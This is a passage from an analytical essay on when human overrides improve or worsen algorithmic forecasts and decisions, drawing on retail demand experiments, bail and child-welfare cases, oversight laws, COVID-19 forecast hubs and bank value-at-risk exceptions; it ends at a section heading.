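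Revilla and colleagues also ran a field experiment with a multinational maker of consumer goods, which supplied a large online retailer in China. They randomly assigned 1,888 products to three arrangements, though they limited the number in the most laborious one. For 873 products, a machine-learning system forecast demand without human intervention. For 746, experienced forecasters could intervene at two of the six steps: estimating how demand divides between regions, and weighing the company's forecast against the retailer's. For the remaining 269, they could intervene at all six. The table gives the average error as a share of actual demand, so 0.50 means that a forecast was off by half.

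| Product and forecast horizon | System alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |

On established products, forecasters who intervened at two steps reduced the error at both horizons. Intervening at every step helped greatly with the longer forecasts but not with the shorter ones. On products less than six months old, intervening at every step roughly doubled the error at both horizons. A new product gives the forecaster little to go on, while the system could at least draw on patterns in other products. This may explain why intervening did harm there, even though a short sales history seems to leave more room for human knowledge.

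The size of these effects is uncertain. Revilla and colleagues analysed only the last of the experiment's 50 weeks, which fell in April 2020, early in the pandemic. About 27 percent of the products were new, so the group with human intervention at every step probably included only about 70 new products. The description of the 13-week measure is also ambiguous, because one sentence could mean that it is the ratio of forecast to actual demand. In that case, 1 would be a perfect score and the ranking for longer forecasts would change. This ambiguity doesn't affect the two-week results.

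The experiment tested the effect of letting forecasters intervene, but not the effect of each intervention. It therefore can't show whether forecasters picked out the system's worst errors or improved most forecasts a little. The average effect may be enough for a company choosing between the arrangements, but it is little evidence of whether anyone can foresee a large error.

Hiring has the selective-outcome problem because employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, compared managers by how often they overrode recommendations and found that those with high override rates made worse hires. If overrides mostly reflected useful private information, these managers should have made better hires.

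### Why some overrides help

The settings differ in what people knew, what they could learn from experience and what kind of override they could make.

| Setting | What people knew and the model did not | Outcomes they could learn from | Form of override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail court | Notes on threats, health, address | Released defendants only | Release or detain | 90% of judges worse than the algorithm |
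| Child-welfare hotline | The call, and correct records | Mainly investigated calls | Investigate or not | More departures from wrong scores |
| Established products | Promotions, stock, production plans | Sales within weeks | Any change at the permitted steps | Better in three of four comparisons |
| New products | The same, but little history | Few for that product | Any change at the permitted steps | Much worse with people at all six steps |

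Having information that the model lacks is not enough to make people's overrides accurate. Every judge in the bail court received the same kind of report, but most used it badly. The forecasters could ask colleagues about marketing plans for new products, and they still doubled the error. The hotline workers' information was better because they could verify it and it often bore directly on what the model had got wrong. A judge who sees that a defendant has no telephone number also learns something true that the algorithm doesn't use, but it hardly changes the risk.

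An explanation based on feedback fits the retail results, where people helped with the products whose sales they had been able to follow. It may also explain why the better judges were no more experienced than the others. A judge never finds out that she detained somebody needlessly, but she will probably hear about a release that ends in a violent crime. The selective-outcome problem therefore affects judges' learning as well as researchers' measurements, and long practice could make a judge more confident without making her more accurate. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. That would help judges learn whom not to release, but it would not reveal needless detentions.

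Formal incentives can't explain the gap between good and bad judges, who did the same job under the same law. Informal pressure might explain it, if some judges fear blame for a release more than others. The weaker judges' reaction to an unrelated violent crime fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simple error about risk. Among sales planners, the excess of bad upward adjustments could come from pressure to meet targets or from sincere optimism, and the direction of the errors alone isn't enough to determine which.

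An organisation can limit the damage from bad overrides more easily when they are numerical adjustments than when they are yes-or-no decisions. It can learn from past records to apply only a third of a planner's increase, but a judge must either detain or release a defendant. For yes-or-no decisions, the organisation has to control who may override and for what reasons. The bail results support controlling who may override, since the differences between judges persisted over time. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too noisy to identify reliably which judges beat the algorithm. A court could more easily require judges to name the fact behind each override, and then check which kinds of fact are associated with lower misconduct.

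### Laws that require human oversight

Many governments require a person to oversee algorithmic decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defines it precisely.

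Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies require. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output without thought. Giving people real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because they accept bad advice and reject good advice. For example, police officers in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were, while American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, allow agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and shift the blame for errors to front-line staff.

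He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing and show evidence that its staff can oversee it, not that it leave the decisions to the algorithm. The public would review the justification and evidence before the agency could start using the algorithm. By this standard, the bail court would have had to show that its judges' overrides reduced misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that it would have failed.

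The strongest counterargument comes from the hotline, which Green mentions as an exception. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that technical faults are always a risk, and that staff there limited the harm from one because they could override the scores. A record from months without faults would miss this benefit and show only the errors that overrides add. Suppose overrides add 2 errors per 100 decisions while a system works normally, but prevent 20 per 100 while its data are faulty. Overrides then reduce total errors if the data are faulty more than one month in eleven. If errors during a fault do more harm, overrides can be worth keeping even when faults are rarer than that.

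This argument depends on how else an agency could detect the fault. In Allegheny County, some inputs were zero much more often than they should have been, and a simple program could have flagged this by comparing the frequency of zeros with past data. Such a check has no downside in months without a fault, and its alarm covers every score at once. It would not have helped when only the call made clear that a particular family was in danger, and the right to override is best justified in such cases.

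## What the COVID-19 pandemic showed

In March 2020, governments in many countries closed cinemas, schools and offices within a few weeks. Models built on earlier data now had to work in conditions absent from that data, as anyone who followed the news knew. Forecasting teams soon began to publish weekly predictions of the epidemic itself, which researchers later compared with the outcomes. The pandemic is therefore a natural experiment on warnings that apply to a whole period. In each case, one can ask who could have known that a model would fail, when, and whether anyone acted.

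### Models built before the pandemic

By late March 2020, people could tell without a drift detector that models of ordinary daily life had become unreliable. Knowing how to correct them was much harder, as some invented examples illustrate.

Suppose an electricity company forecasts demand from the temperature, the hour and the day of the week. A lockdown empties the offices, so the weekday forecasts will be wrong. The company can't tell from the news how wrong, because offices now use less power but homes use more. After a few days it can measure the error. If the model forecasts 100 units and demand is 85, subtracting 15 fixes the forecast. As the lockdown eases and demand recovers, the same correction becomes too large. Once demand passes 92.5, the correction is more than twice the model's error and makes the forecast worse. The announcement of a lockdown is reason to distrust the model,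 but the company can get the size of the correction only from recent outcomes, and it has to keep revising it.

Suppose a hospital uses an automatic alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the alert sounds for 2 percent of routine patients and 40 percent of seriously ill ones. With 900 routine and 100 seriously ill patients, it sounds 58 times. The hospital then cancels routine operations and admits people with the new disease, so that it has 300 routine and 200 seriously ill patients, and the alert sounds 86 times. The nurses now get about 50 percent more alerts from half as many patients. This may mean that the alert is reacting to fevers unrelated to sepsis, or that more of the patients need treatment. The staff can foresee that the alert will behave differently, but they need diagnoses to decide whether to ignore it. Switching it off would stop the true alarms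 as well as the false ones.

Suppose a shop that normally sells 100 packs of pasta a week suddenly sells 300. The manager knows that the forecasting software, which works from past sales, can't be trusted with next week's order. If customers were stockpiling, sales will drop below 100. If they are cooking at home because the restaurants have closed, sales will stay above 100. The week's sales fit both explanations, so the manager can't tell from them whether to order more or less than usual.

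### The forecasts and how researchers scored them

Epidemic forecasters repeatedly faced changes of this kind, and they left a public record of their forecasts. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and of cases in July 2020, and it also collected forecasts of hospital admissions. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who include the Hub's leaders, counted more than 70 million predictions in its first 18 months. Each week the Hub merged the teams' forecasts into an ensemble (here, a combination of different models rather than multiple runs of one model). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the result on its website.

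The Hub compared every model with a deliberately simple baseline, which forecasts that the coming weeks will have as many cases as the last one and puts a wide interval around that number. The main measure was the weighted interval score. For an interval that should miss a share α of outcomes, the penalty is

penalty = (α/2)·(width of the interval) + (distance from the interval to the outcome)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. The score averages these penalties over several intervals, together with the error of the central forecast. A lower score is better.

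For example, a 95 percent interval from 80,000 to 120,000 cases has a penalty of 0.025 × 40,000 = 1,000 if the outcome falls inside it. If 150,000 cases occur, the penalty is 31,000. An interval twice as wide, from 60,000 to 140,000, has penalties of 2,000 and 12,000. The wider interval's penalty is 1,000 higher when the outcome falls inside both intervals and 19,000 lower when 150,000 cases occur, so its average penalty is lower if such surges happen in more than one week in twenty. A forecaster who underestimates the chance of a surge can therefore score worse than the baseline even with better central forecasts.

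### Failures when cases rose

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 26 models, two of them simple baselines. The forecasts date from July 2020 to December 2021 and cover one to four weeks ahead. Only 7 of 22 teams' models beat the Hub's baseline at the state level. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the share of actual case counts that fell within the 95 percent intervals dropped below 50 percent. In November 2020 this happened even to the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts, which were normally among the most reliable. Most teams predicted too few cases while the epidemic grew and too many while it shrank. The baseline always predicts no change, but it beat most of them in both phases because its intervals were wider.

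The averages were less alarming. Reich and colleagues found that the ensemble's one-week intervals, which should have contained 95 percent of outcomes, contained 89 to 92 percent for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. For cases three and four weeks ahead, the intervals contained less than 80 percent of outcomes.

The growth-phase figures make the forecasts look worse than they were, because the researchers sorted weeks into phases by what happened in them. Temperature forecasts judged only on the hottest days look too low for the same reason. Suppose surges make up 10 percent of weeks, and a forecaster's 95 percent intervals fail only during surges. Coverage could then be 95 percent overall and 50 percent in surges, even though the forecaster had done nothing wrong. Reich and colleagues knew about this problem but still concluded that the forecasts were systematically overconfident, because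 coverage stayed low for several weeks in a row and in more than one wave.

A run of failures is weaker evidence at long horizons, since one sudden surge can spoil four weekly forecasts that teams made before it began. Failures in forecasts for the following week are harder to excuse because teams can use the latest count.

Forecasts of deaths did much better under the same conditions. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) examined 28 models over 79 weeks. The ensemble's error score was 0.61 times the baseline's, and it was the only model whose 50 and 95 percent intervals both had close to the right coverage. People who die of the disease have usually tested positive earlier, so reported cases give advance notice of deaths. Nothing in ordinary public health data gives similar notice of cases. Since many of the same teams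 produced both kinds of forecast, the contrast suggests that the case forecasts failed mainly for lack of information.

### Could anyone recognise a surge in time?

Lopez and colleagues defined the phases by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when this number is above 1. They acknowledge that one can only estimate the current phase. The estimate depends on reported cases, which reflect infections from some days before and may later be revised.

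Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as a confident prediction of growth if it gave at least a 75 percent chance of more COVID-19 cases than in the latest week. Such forecasts were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, and less common for weeks in which the epidemic was growing. Many models therefore gave a high probability of a continued rise just before the rise ended.

Still, in the winter, Delta and Omicron waves, the ensemble and other models often predicted that cases might or probably would rise, but not how fast. After the first of these waves, a user could therefore have adopted the simple rule of expecting the intervals to be too narrow once cases start to climb quickly. Following this rule requires recognizing that a surge is under way, but not forecasting when the next one will begin. The evidence for the rule was available by the end of 2020, before Delta and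 Omicron, but it rested on very few national surges, and fifty states that surge together provide much less evidence than fifty separate surges.

Teams tried to improve case forecasts with signals that might change before case counts do, such as internet searches, medical claims and online surveys. According to Reich and colleagues, these signals improved forecasts modestly, but mostly when cases were stable, and the improvement often disappeared when cases rose quickly. A developer who tested the signals on average accuracy would have concluded that they helped, even though they often failed in the weeks when accurate forecasts mattered most.

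Another gap was that only 3 of the 26 case models assumed that social distancing would change during the forecast period. Cramer and colleagues point out that forecasts can also influence behaviour. If people read that a large wave is coming and stay at home, the wave may be smaller than predicted, and the forecast will count as an error even though it helped reduce infections.

### Choosing which model to trust

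Even users who knew that some forecasts would fail still needed to know which ones. Giving more weight to models that have done well recently is an automated way to predict this. The Hub built an ensemble weighted this way, but its forecasts of cases were no better than the plain median of all the models. Reich and colleagues found that a model could outperform the ensemble for several weeks and then do much worse.

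One model, Karlen-pypm, predicted rises in cases fairly well, partly because it used current data on variants of the virus. But it often predicted far too many cases near the peak. To know when to rely on it, a user would have had to know when the rise was about to end, which the forecasts were supposed to predict.

The death forecasts show the same instability. Every model made the best forecast for at least one place and week, and the ensemble did so least often. The ensemble was the most accurate overall because it was rarely among the worst. In its worst week for forecasts four weeks ahead, in early December 2020, 15 of 26 other models were more accurate. But the rankings changed so much that a user had little basis for choosing those 15 in advance.

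LNQ-ens1 may be an exception. It was the most accurate case model by most of Lopez and colleagues' measures, and its 95 percent intervals had close to the right coverage in every phase. It combined three machine-learning models, and its developers set the weights by hand each week after looking at the previous week's results. Its success could mean that experienced people can tell which of their models to trust. But that success could equally have come from one of the component models or from the data, and Lopez and colleagues had no way to separate these explanations. The team also stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its record includes neither the Delta nor the Omicron wave.

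### The decision to stop publishing

The people who ran the forecasting system eventually did issue warnings about whole periods. They came in stages:

| Date | What the forecasters had seen | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Coverage below 50% across the states, even one week ahead | Continued to publish |
| September 2021 | Repeated failures, recently in the Delta wave | The Hub cut its official case forecasts from four weeks to two, then to one |
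| December 2021 | The worst scores so far, as Omicron spread | CDC stopped posting case forecasts |
| January 2022 | Recent failures one to four weeks ahead | The government continued to withhold case forecasts |

The Hub made the September cuts on the 6th and the 27th, and on the 27th it also limited its forecasts of hospital admissions to 14 days. It had not set a criterion in advance. After studying the record, Reich and colleagues settled on an informal rule that a forecast is fit to publish only if coverage of its 95 percent intervals never stays below 50 percent for more than three consecutive weeks. Almost all the suspended forecasts had broken this rule. Because they chose the rule after seeing that record, this agreement is not evidence that it would work in future.

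The Omicron wave a few months later showed that the Hub had been right to suspend the longer forecasts. At the national level, the intervals in the December forecasts contained the outcome only one week ahead, the one horizon that the Hub had kept. State forecasts were worse, and in the last set that CDC posted, the number of cases fell outside the 95 percent interval in most places at every horizon.

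CDC published case forecasts under its own criteria, which changed over time and allowed forecasts for one week ahead in some weeks and up to four in others. It also attached a strong disclaimer. The Hub continued its work after December, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2021 12 28 weekly report* (2021) records that teams submitted 44 models that week. But the U.S. Department of Health & Human Services' *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022) stated in January that officials would not summarise the case forecasts for the public again "until sustained improvements in performance are observed". The same notice advised against using any of the ensemble forecasts to decide whether or when a trend would change rapidly. CDC (2023) repeated this warning when it ended its death forecasts in March 2023.

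A rule based on past failures responds slowly. Forecasts fail the Hub's rule only after four bad weeks in a row. The fourth failure becomes visible four weeks after the first bad forecast is made if the forecasts look one week ahead, and seven weeks after if they look four weeks ahead. Omicron accounted for nearly all US infections about five weeks after it first appeared in the country. The Hub's warning came in time for Omicron because two earlier waves had exposed the weakness, but CDC decided to withdraw the remaining forecasts only after the Omicron wave had begun.

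It is also not obvious that withdrawing the forecasts was right. The ensemble beat the baseline on average at every horizon, and Lopez and colleagues found that it did so in every phase. Someone who lost access to it and assumed that next week would resemble this week was probably worse off. Wider intervals might have been a compromise, and the adaptive intervals described earlier would have widened automatically after the first misses. Reich and colleagues considered adjusting the ensemble based on its past errors but feared that the intervals could become too wide for real decisions.

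The case for withdrawing a forecast depends on how people use it. A hospital manager who plans beds by treating the top of a 95 percent interval as the worst case may be better off with no interval than with one that misses the actual number half the time in a surge. A manager who already discounts the intervals would lose useful information if the forecast were withdrawn. Lopez and colleagues' evaluation ends when publication stopped, so it doesn't show how long the forecasts remained unreliable or when CDC could safely have brought them back.

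### People against models in Germany and Poland

People had information that most of the models lacked, such as the announcement of a lockdown on the evening news. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this information made people better forecasters. For 21 weeks from October 2020, volunteers used a web page to enter a central forecast and a range for each country's cases and deaths. The researchers averaged these into a crowd forecast and compared it with an ensemble of other teams' models from the German and Polish Forecast Hub. They also entered two models of their own, which they deliberately did not adjust by hand. One, a renewal model, estimates the current reproduction number and assumes it will stay the same. The other, a convolution model, predicts deaths from earlier cases.

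The table gives scores two weeks ahead relative to the ensemble, so a number below 1 is better than the ensemble.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of other models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

The crowd's penalty was 11 percent lower than the ensemble's for cases and 26 percent higher for deaths. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people are relatively good at foreseeing trends that are hard to put into equations, but poor at judging the exact relation between cases and later deaths, which many models calculate directly.

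The crowd also made fewer very large errors on cases. The standard deviation of its scores was 0.76 times the ensemble's, and a few very bad forecasts strongly affected the averages for all the methods. When cases in Germany stopped rising and began to fall in November 2020, every method missed the turn and predicted too many cases. The crowd adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues think the volunteers may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules introduced on 11 November, both of which would reduce the number of reported cases. If so, the volunteers had private information of the broken-leg kind, which helped them correct their forecasts sooner but not foresee the turn.

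The volunteers were badly overconfident about their own forecasts. Their 90 percent intervals contained only 55 percent of the case counts two weeks ahead and 38 percent four weeks ahead. The intervals were narrower than the ensemble's and widened very little for more distant weeks. The volunteers still beat the ensemble at forecasting cases because their central forecasts were better, although they were worse at judging how wrong they might be. If asked when to worry about a forecast, they would have given too few warnings, at least about their own.

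The crowd was also small, with 32 participants, mostly from one research centre in London. A typical forecast combined predictions from six of them. Most dropped out after a single submission, and the only two who forecast every week were study authors. The ensemble they competed against contained five models on average, far fewer than the American one. With two countries and 21 weeks, there were at most 42 case forecasts at each horizon, and many of these covered the same rise or fall.

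A forecast that is less accurate than an ensemble can still improve it. The official German and Polish ensemble, which included the crowd and the renewal model, had a relative score of 0.90 on cases and 1.01 on deaths. The convolution model did worse than the ensemble on deaths, but including it would have improved the ensemble at every horizon because its errors differed from those of the other models.

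### Combined forecasts and the Omicron wave

A similar pattern appeared in the United States. Between January and June 2021, 68 members of Metaculus and 323 members of Good Judgment Open, two websites where people forecast public events, predicted national cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. Combining their forecasts with forecasts from 46 computer models improved the predictions of cases but made little difference to the predictions of deaths. The evidence is thin because it covers only six outcomes of each kind, from months when cases were mostly falling. Many people also skipped surveys, and the size of the improvement depended on how the researchers filled in the missing forecasts.

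In all six surveys, the crowd's central forecast of cases and the computer models' central forecast were both too high or both too low, so their errors didn't cancel. The crowd was closer to the truth more often, so including it still helped. But a user who took the gap between the two forecasts as the range of likely outcomes would have been wrong every time.

The Omicron wave was a harder test. From November 2021 to March 2022, Metaculus worked with Virginia's health department on a project in which 129 people answered 60 questions about the state's epidemic. Their combined forecasts of cases up to four weeks ahead were about as accurate as those of the Hub's ensemble. Both predicted too few cases during the surge.

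By the middle of December, forecasters on Metaculus put Omicron's advantage in growth rate over the previous variant at 30 percent, not far below the eventual estimate of 37 percent. Yet their forecasts of cases that month stayed close to the latest count instead of continuing the exponential growth that such an advantage implies. This was partly because each question had an upper limit, which the number of cases eventually passed, but the combined forecast remained well below that limit until the last few days. As with the electricity company, people could know that the old pattern no longer held and still correct for it far too little.

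### Did people know which forecasts would fail?

None of these comparisons shows whether people can tell when a model is about to make a large error, because people made their own forecasts and nobody asked them to judge the models'. The crowd in Germany and Poland made fewer large errors than the ensemble, but it could have done so without knowing when the ensemble would make one.

On 20 December 2021, CDC published a model's estimate that Omicron had caused 73 percent of US infections in the week of 12 to 18 December, with an interval from 34 to 95 percent. Many forecasters on Metaculus objected that this was implausible given how fast the variant was growing. To illustrate, if a variant causes 3 percent of infections one week and its odds against the older variant increase sixfold in a week, it should cause about 16 percent the next week. An estimate of 73 percent would then be too high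 unless the starting share or the growth rate was wrong. CDC later revised its estimate to 22.5 percent, below the bottom of the original interval.

The forecasters were right about both the error and its direction, and anyone could check their reasoning. But they had already seen the estimate, so they detected the error rather than anticipating it. This case is also a single success that observers picked out afterwards. Nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate or precision of such objections without a count of the times people objected to estimates that proved correct.

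In a proper test, human forecasters would have estimated each week the probability that the outcome would fall outside the ensemble's interval. Because failures came in runs, the test would also need a simple baseline, such as predicting a miss whenever the most recently scored forecast missed. That rule would catch many failures within a wave but never the first, so the forecasters would have to show their value mainly by warning of a run before it began.

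## What financial crashes and recessions showed

Banks that trade in financial markets use models to forecast every day how much they could lose the next day, and regulators make them count the days when they lost more than forecast. These counts show when the models failed in 2007, 2008 and 2020. Other records show what bankers, fund managers and regulators did once they had reason to distrust a model.

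### Value-at-risk and its exceptions

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank is expected to exceed on only a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is $100 million, it should lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR forecasts the size of losses but not which way prices will move.

A day when a bank's loss exceeds its VaR is called an exception. Each quarter, banks count their exceptions over the preceding 250 business days, according to *Regulatory Capital*, a guide from the OCC, a US bank regulator. A correct model should have two or three in that time. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crisis* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a study by Federal Reserve staff, explains that the count uses the loss the bank would have made if it had held the previous evening's positions unchanged, excluding fees.

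The number of exceptions affects how much capital the bank needs. The bank adds its VaR to a second VaR calculated from the most stressful period on record, and multiplies the sum by 3 if it had four exceptions or fewer. The multiplier rises in steps to 4 for ten or more.

This test is weak over a single year. If exceptions occur independently, a correct model has five or more in about 11 percent of years. A model with twice the proper rate of exceptions has four or fewer in 44 percent of years and so avoids any penalty. But in a crisis, models have far more than four or five exceptions.

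### UBS and Deutsche Bank in the financial crisis

UBS had its first exceptions since 1998 in the third quarter of 2007, when problems with American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) spread to other markets. The trade press report *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* gives 16 for that quarter. A correct model would have had about 21 exceptions over the previous eight and a half years, so UBS's VaR had probably been too high for most of that time. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, likewise found that the VaR of several large banks was highly conservative before the crisis.

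UBS's *Registration Document* records 29 exceptions for 2007 and 50 for 2008, when they occurred on about one trading day in five. Deutsche Bank had 35 in 2008, against an expected two or three. UBS had no exceptions in the first half of 2007, 16 in the third quarter, and 63 from then until the end of 2008. By the end of September 2007, anyone who saw the count had strong grounds to distrust the next day's figure, and would have been right for more than a year.

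The 2008 count was high even though UBS had removed its subprime positions from the calculation at the start of that year. UBS attributes the exceptions in the rest of its trading mainly to extreme market movements and to hedges that stopped moving in line with the positions they were meant to protect.

Part of the problem was that UBS calculated VaR by historical simulation, which applies past market movements to today's positions and uses one of the largest resulting losses as the VaR. UBS used five years of data, or about 1,250 days. The worst one percent is 12.5 days, so the VaR is roughly the thirteenth-worst loss. Even after ten new losses larger than any before, the thirteenth-worst is still a loss from the earlier, calm years. UBS acknowledges that this method responds slowly when markets become turbulent.

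*UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary of the bank's own inquiry, describes UBS analysts who warned about the subprime mortgage market in 2007 while the teams trading mortgage securities asked for permission to take more risk. The Swiss banking supervisor, SFBC (2008), found that major risks had gone unrecognised until the crisis unfolded, so the analysts' warnings had little effect on what the bank did. The warnings are also poor evidence that the analysts could generally foresee crashes, because there is no count of their false alarms.

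During 2008, UBS relied less on VaR and more on stress tests, in which people imagine a bad scenario and calculate what the bank would lose. Deutsche Bank's experience suggests that stress tests only partly solved the problem. It had adjusted its scenarios in 2008 to reflect the turmoil of 2007 and early 2008, but several still included smaller market movements than occurred that autumn. They also assumed that the bank could sell or hedge its positions faster than proved possible.

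A rising VaR can serve as a warning, but only if the bank reduces its risk in response. Deutsche Bank's VaR estimate rose during 2008, and the bank raised the limit on its overall trading VaR from €110 million to €160 million. It explains that it needed the higher limit to accommodate the effect of recent market data on the calculation.

### Why the first bad day comes without warning

Large market movements tend to come in clusters, and a GARCH model uses this to forecast how large tomorrow's movement is likely to be. The simplest version calculates

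tomorrow's variance = ω + α·(today's return)² + β·(today's variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. A large α makes the forecast react strongly to today's movement, and a large β makes that reaction last longer. Abboud and colleagues estimated an α of 0.286 and a β of 0.587 for a mix of American stocks and bonds, using data up to 6 March 2020.

In an invented example with these numbers, a portfolio's returns normally have a standard deviation of 1 percent a day, which requires an ω of 0.127. If returns follow a bell curve, VaR at the 99 percent level is 2.33 times the standard deviation. After a calm period, the portfolio loses 5 percent in a day. The new variance is 0.127 + 0.286 × 25 + 0.587 × 1 = 7.86, so the standard deviation rises to 2.8 percent and VaR to 6.5 percent.

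The table compares this with historical simulation over 250 days, which takes the third-worst loss as the VaR. The three worst losses before the first day were 2.8, 2.5 and 2.4 percent.

| Day | Loss that day | GARCH VaR for that day | Historical VaR for that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 6.7% | 3.0% |

Historical simulation has three exceptions and GARCH only one, but GARCH's exception is the largest loss, on the day when a warning would have been most useful. The model cannot predict from a calm series of returns that the calm is about to end.

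The gap between the two models could also serve as a warning, but only after turbulence has started. On day 1 the models agree almost exactly. On day 2 the GARCH figure is 2.6 times the historical one, so a risk manager who saw both would know that at least one was badly wrong. By then, the manager would already know about the turbulence from the 5 percent loss.

The GARCH forecast also stays high for a while after a single shock. If the price had not changed on day 2, VaR for day 3 would still have been 5.1 percent, more than twice its normal level. A bank that halved its positions whenever VaR doubled would halve them after every isolated shock.

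### March 2020

In the first quarter of 2020, the nine systemically important banks in Abboud and colleagues' data had 57 exceptions, compared with about 6 expected if their models had been correct. *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1* lists eight at Wells Fargo, seven each at JP Morgan and Bank of America, six each at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, four each at Citi and State Street, and none at BNY Mellon. On some days losses were more than four times VaR. BNP Paribas had nine exceptions, more than in the entire earlier financial crisis, according to *BNP incurs nine VAR breaches in Q1*.

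Abboud and colleagues tested whether better models would have avoided this by applying several to simple portfolios and counting the exceptions in the same quarter. A correct model should have had about 0.6 exceptions.

| Risk model | US stocks | Treasury bonds | Corporate bonds | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week old | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
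| GARCH, coefficients updated daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, coefficients from 2019 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| GARCH, coefficients from 2019, data a week old | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

The model that reacted fastest did best, but on the mixed portfolio it still had about ten times as many exceptions as it should have. It missed the first bad day and kept underestimating the next day's risk as the turmoil grew.

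One possible reason is that the market's behaviour had changed. When Abboud and colleagues re-estimated the model at the end of March, α had risen from 0.286 to 0.394, so one large movement now raised the next day's variance more. In the invented portfolio, with the same ω, the higher coefficients would have put VaR for day 2 at 7.6 percent instead of 6.5 percent. But the evidence for a real change is weak, because the rise in α is about as large as the standard error of the later estimate.

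Abboud and colleagues conclude that unusual markets, rather than poor models, caused most of the exceptions. This is a fair defence of the banks, which averaged 6.3 exceptions each on far more complicated portfolios. But for anyone who relied on the forecasts, a loss that should have occurred on one day in a hundred occurred on about one in ten, and the available alternatives would have been no better. The banks' count may also make their models look better than they were, since setting VaR too high in normal times leaves some margin for a crisis.

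### Predicting the next exception

*Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) found that exceptions in the previous ten business days predicted further exceptions on individual trading desks. So did the level of the VIX, an index of the stock-market volatility that option prices imply. Past exceptions became a better predictor during the pandemic. A correct VaR model would already have taken such information into account, so these results are also evidence of a flaw in the models.

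To see how useful such a warning would be, suppose a bank has eight exceptions in a year of 250 trading days and flags the ten trading days after each one. Two of the exceptions are isolated, and the other six fall in a run of 16 trading days that begins and ends with an exception.

| | Exception | No exception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged days | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Other days | 3 | 202 | 205 |
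| Total | 8 | 242 | 250 |

The warning catches five of the eight exceptions (63 percent), but only 11 percent of the days it flags are exceptions. A large loss is about eight times as likely on a flagged day as on an unflagged day. That could justify holding smaller positions on flagged days if reducing them is cheap. The warning never catches the first exception in a run, and all its flags after the two isolated exceptions are false alarms.

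### When regulators overrode the alarm

The capital multiplier rises automatically when there are signs of a bad model, and in 2020 regulators overrode it. A bank with a VaR of $100 million for current conditions, a VaR of $200 million for the stressful period, and two exceptions needs 3 × $300 million = $900 million of capital. If a crisis doubles its current VaR, the requirement rises to $1.2 billion. Six more exceptions would then raise the multiplier to 3.75 and the requirement to $1.5 billion. The bank would have to find this extra capital while losing money, and might respond by lending and trading less.

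American regulators first let banks keep the multipliers they had at the end of 2019. Later they excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March 2020 from the count. Abboud and colleagues estimated that the first measure reduced the market-risk capital banks needed by about $3.3 billion, or 9 percent. British regulators offered temporary relief on 30 March, while markets were still in turmoil (Bank of England, *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, 2020).

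The American regulators examined exceptions outside the three weeks and still counted those they attributed to month-end changes in valuations or to risks particular to one bank, which were most of them. Their approach resembles the overrides that worked for the child-welfare hotline, because the regulators had specific, verifiable information that the rule did not use.

The banks' trading results support the decision. Abboud and colleagues report that the largest banks made money on trading in March 2020, because gains on new positions more than offset losses on old ones. In the 2008 crisis, trading dried up and banks suffered large losses. The same number of exceptions could therefore occur at very different levels of danger. Still, nobody can observe how banks would have behaved under the higher requirement, and excluding the exceptions may have weakened the incentive to build models that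 cope with a crisis.

Risk measures can also overestimate risk. Lazar and Zhang, in *Market Risk Measurement*, describe cases from the pandemic in which the regulatory measures did so. This happens because the measures use past data, and a volatile month stays in a one-year record long after markets have calmed down. The models later underestimated risk again. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports more exceptions when volatility returned after 2021, and FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* describes how the war in Ukraine led to such errors in European banks' models.

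### Disasters written by hand

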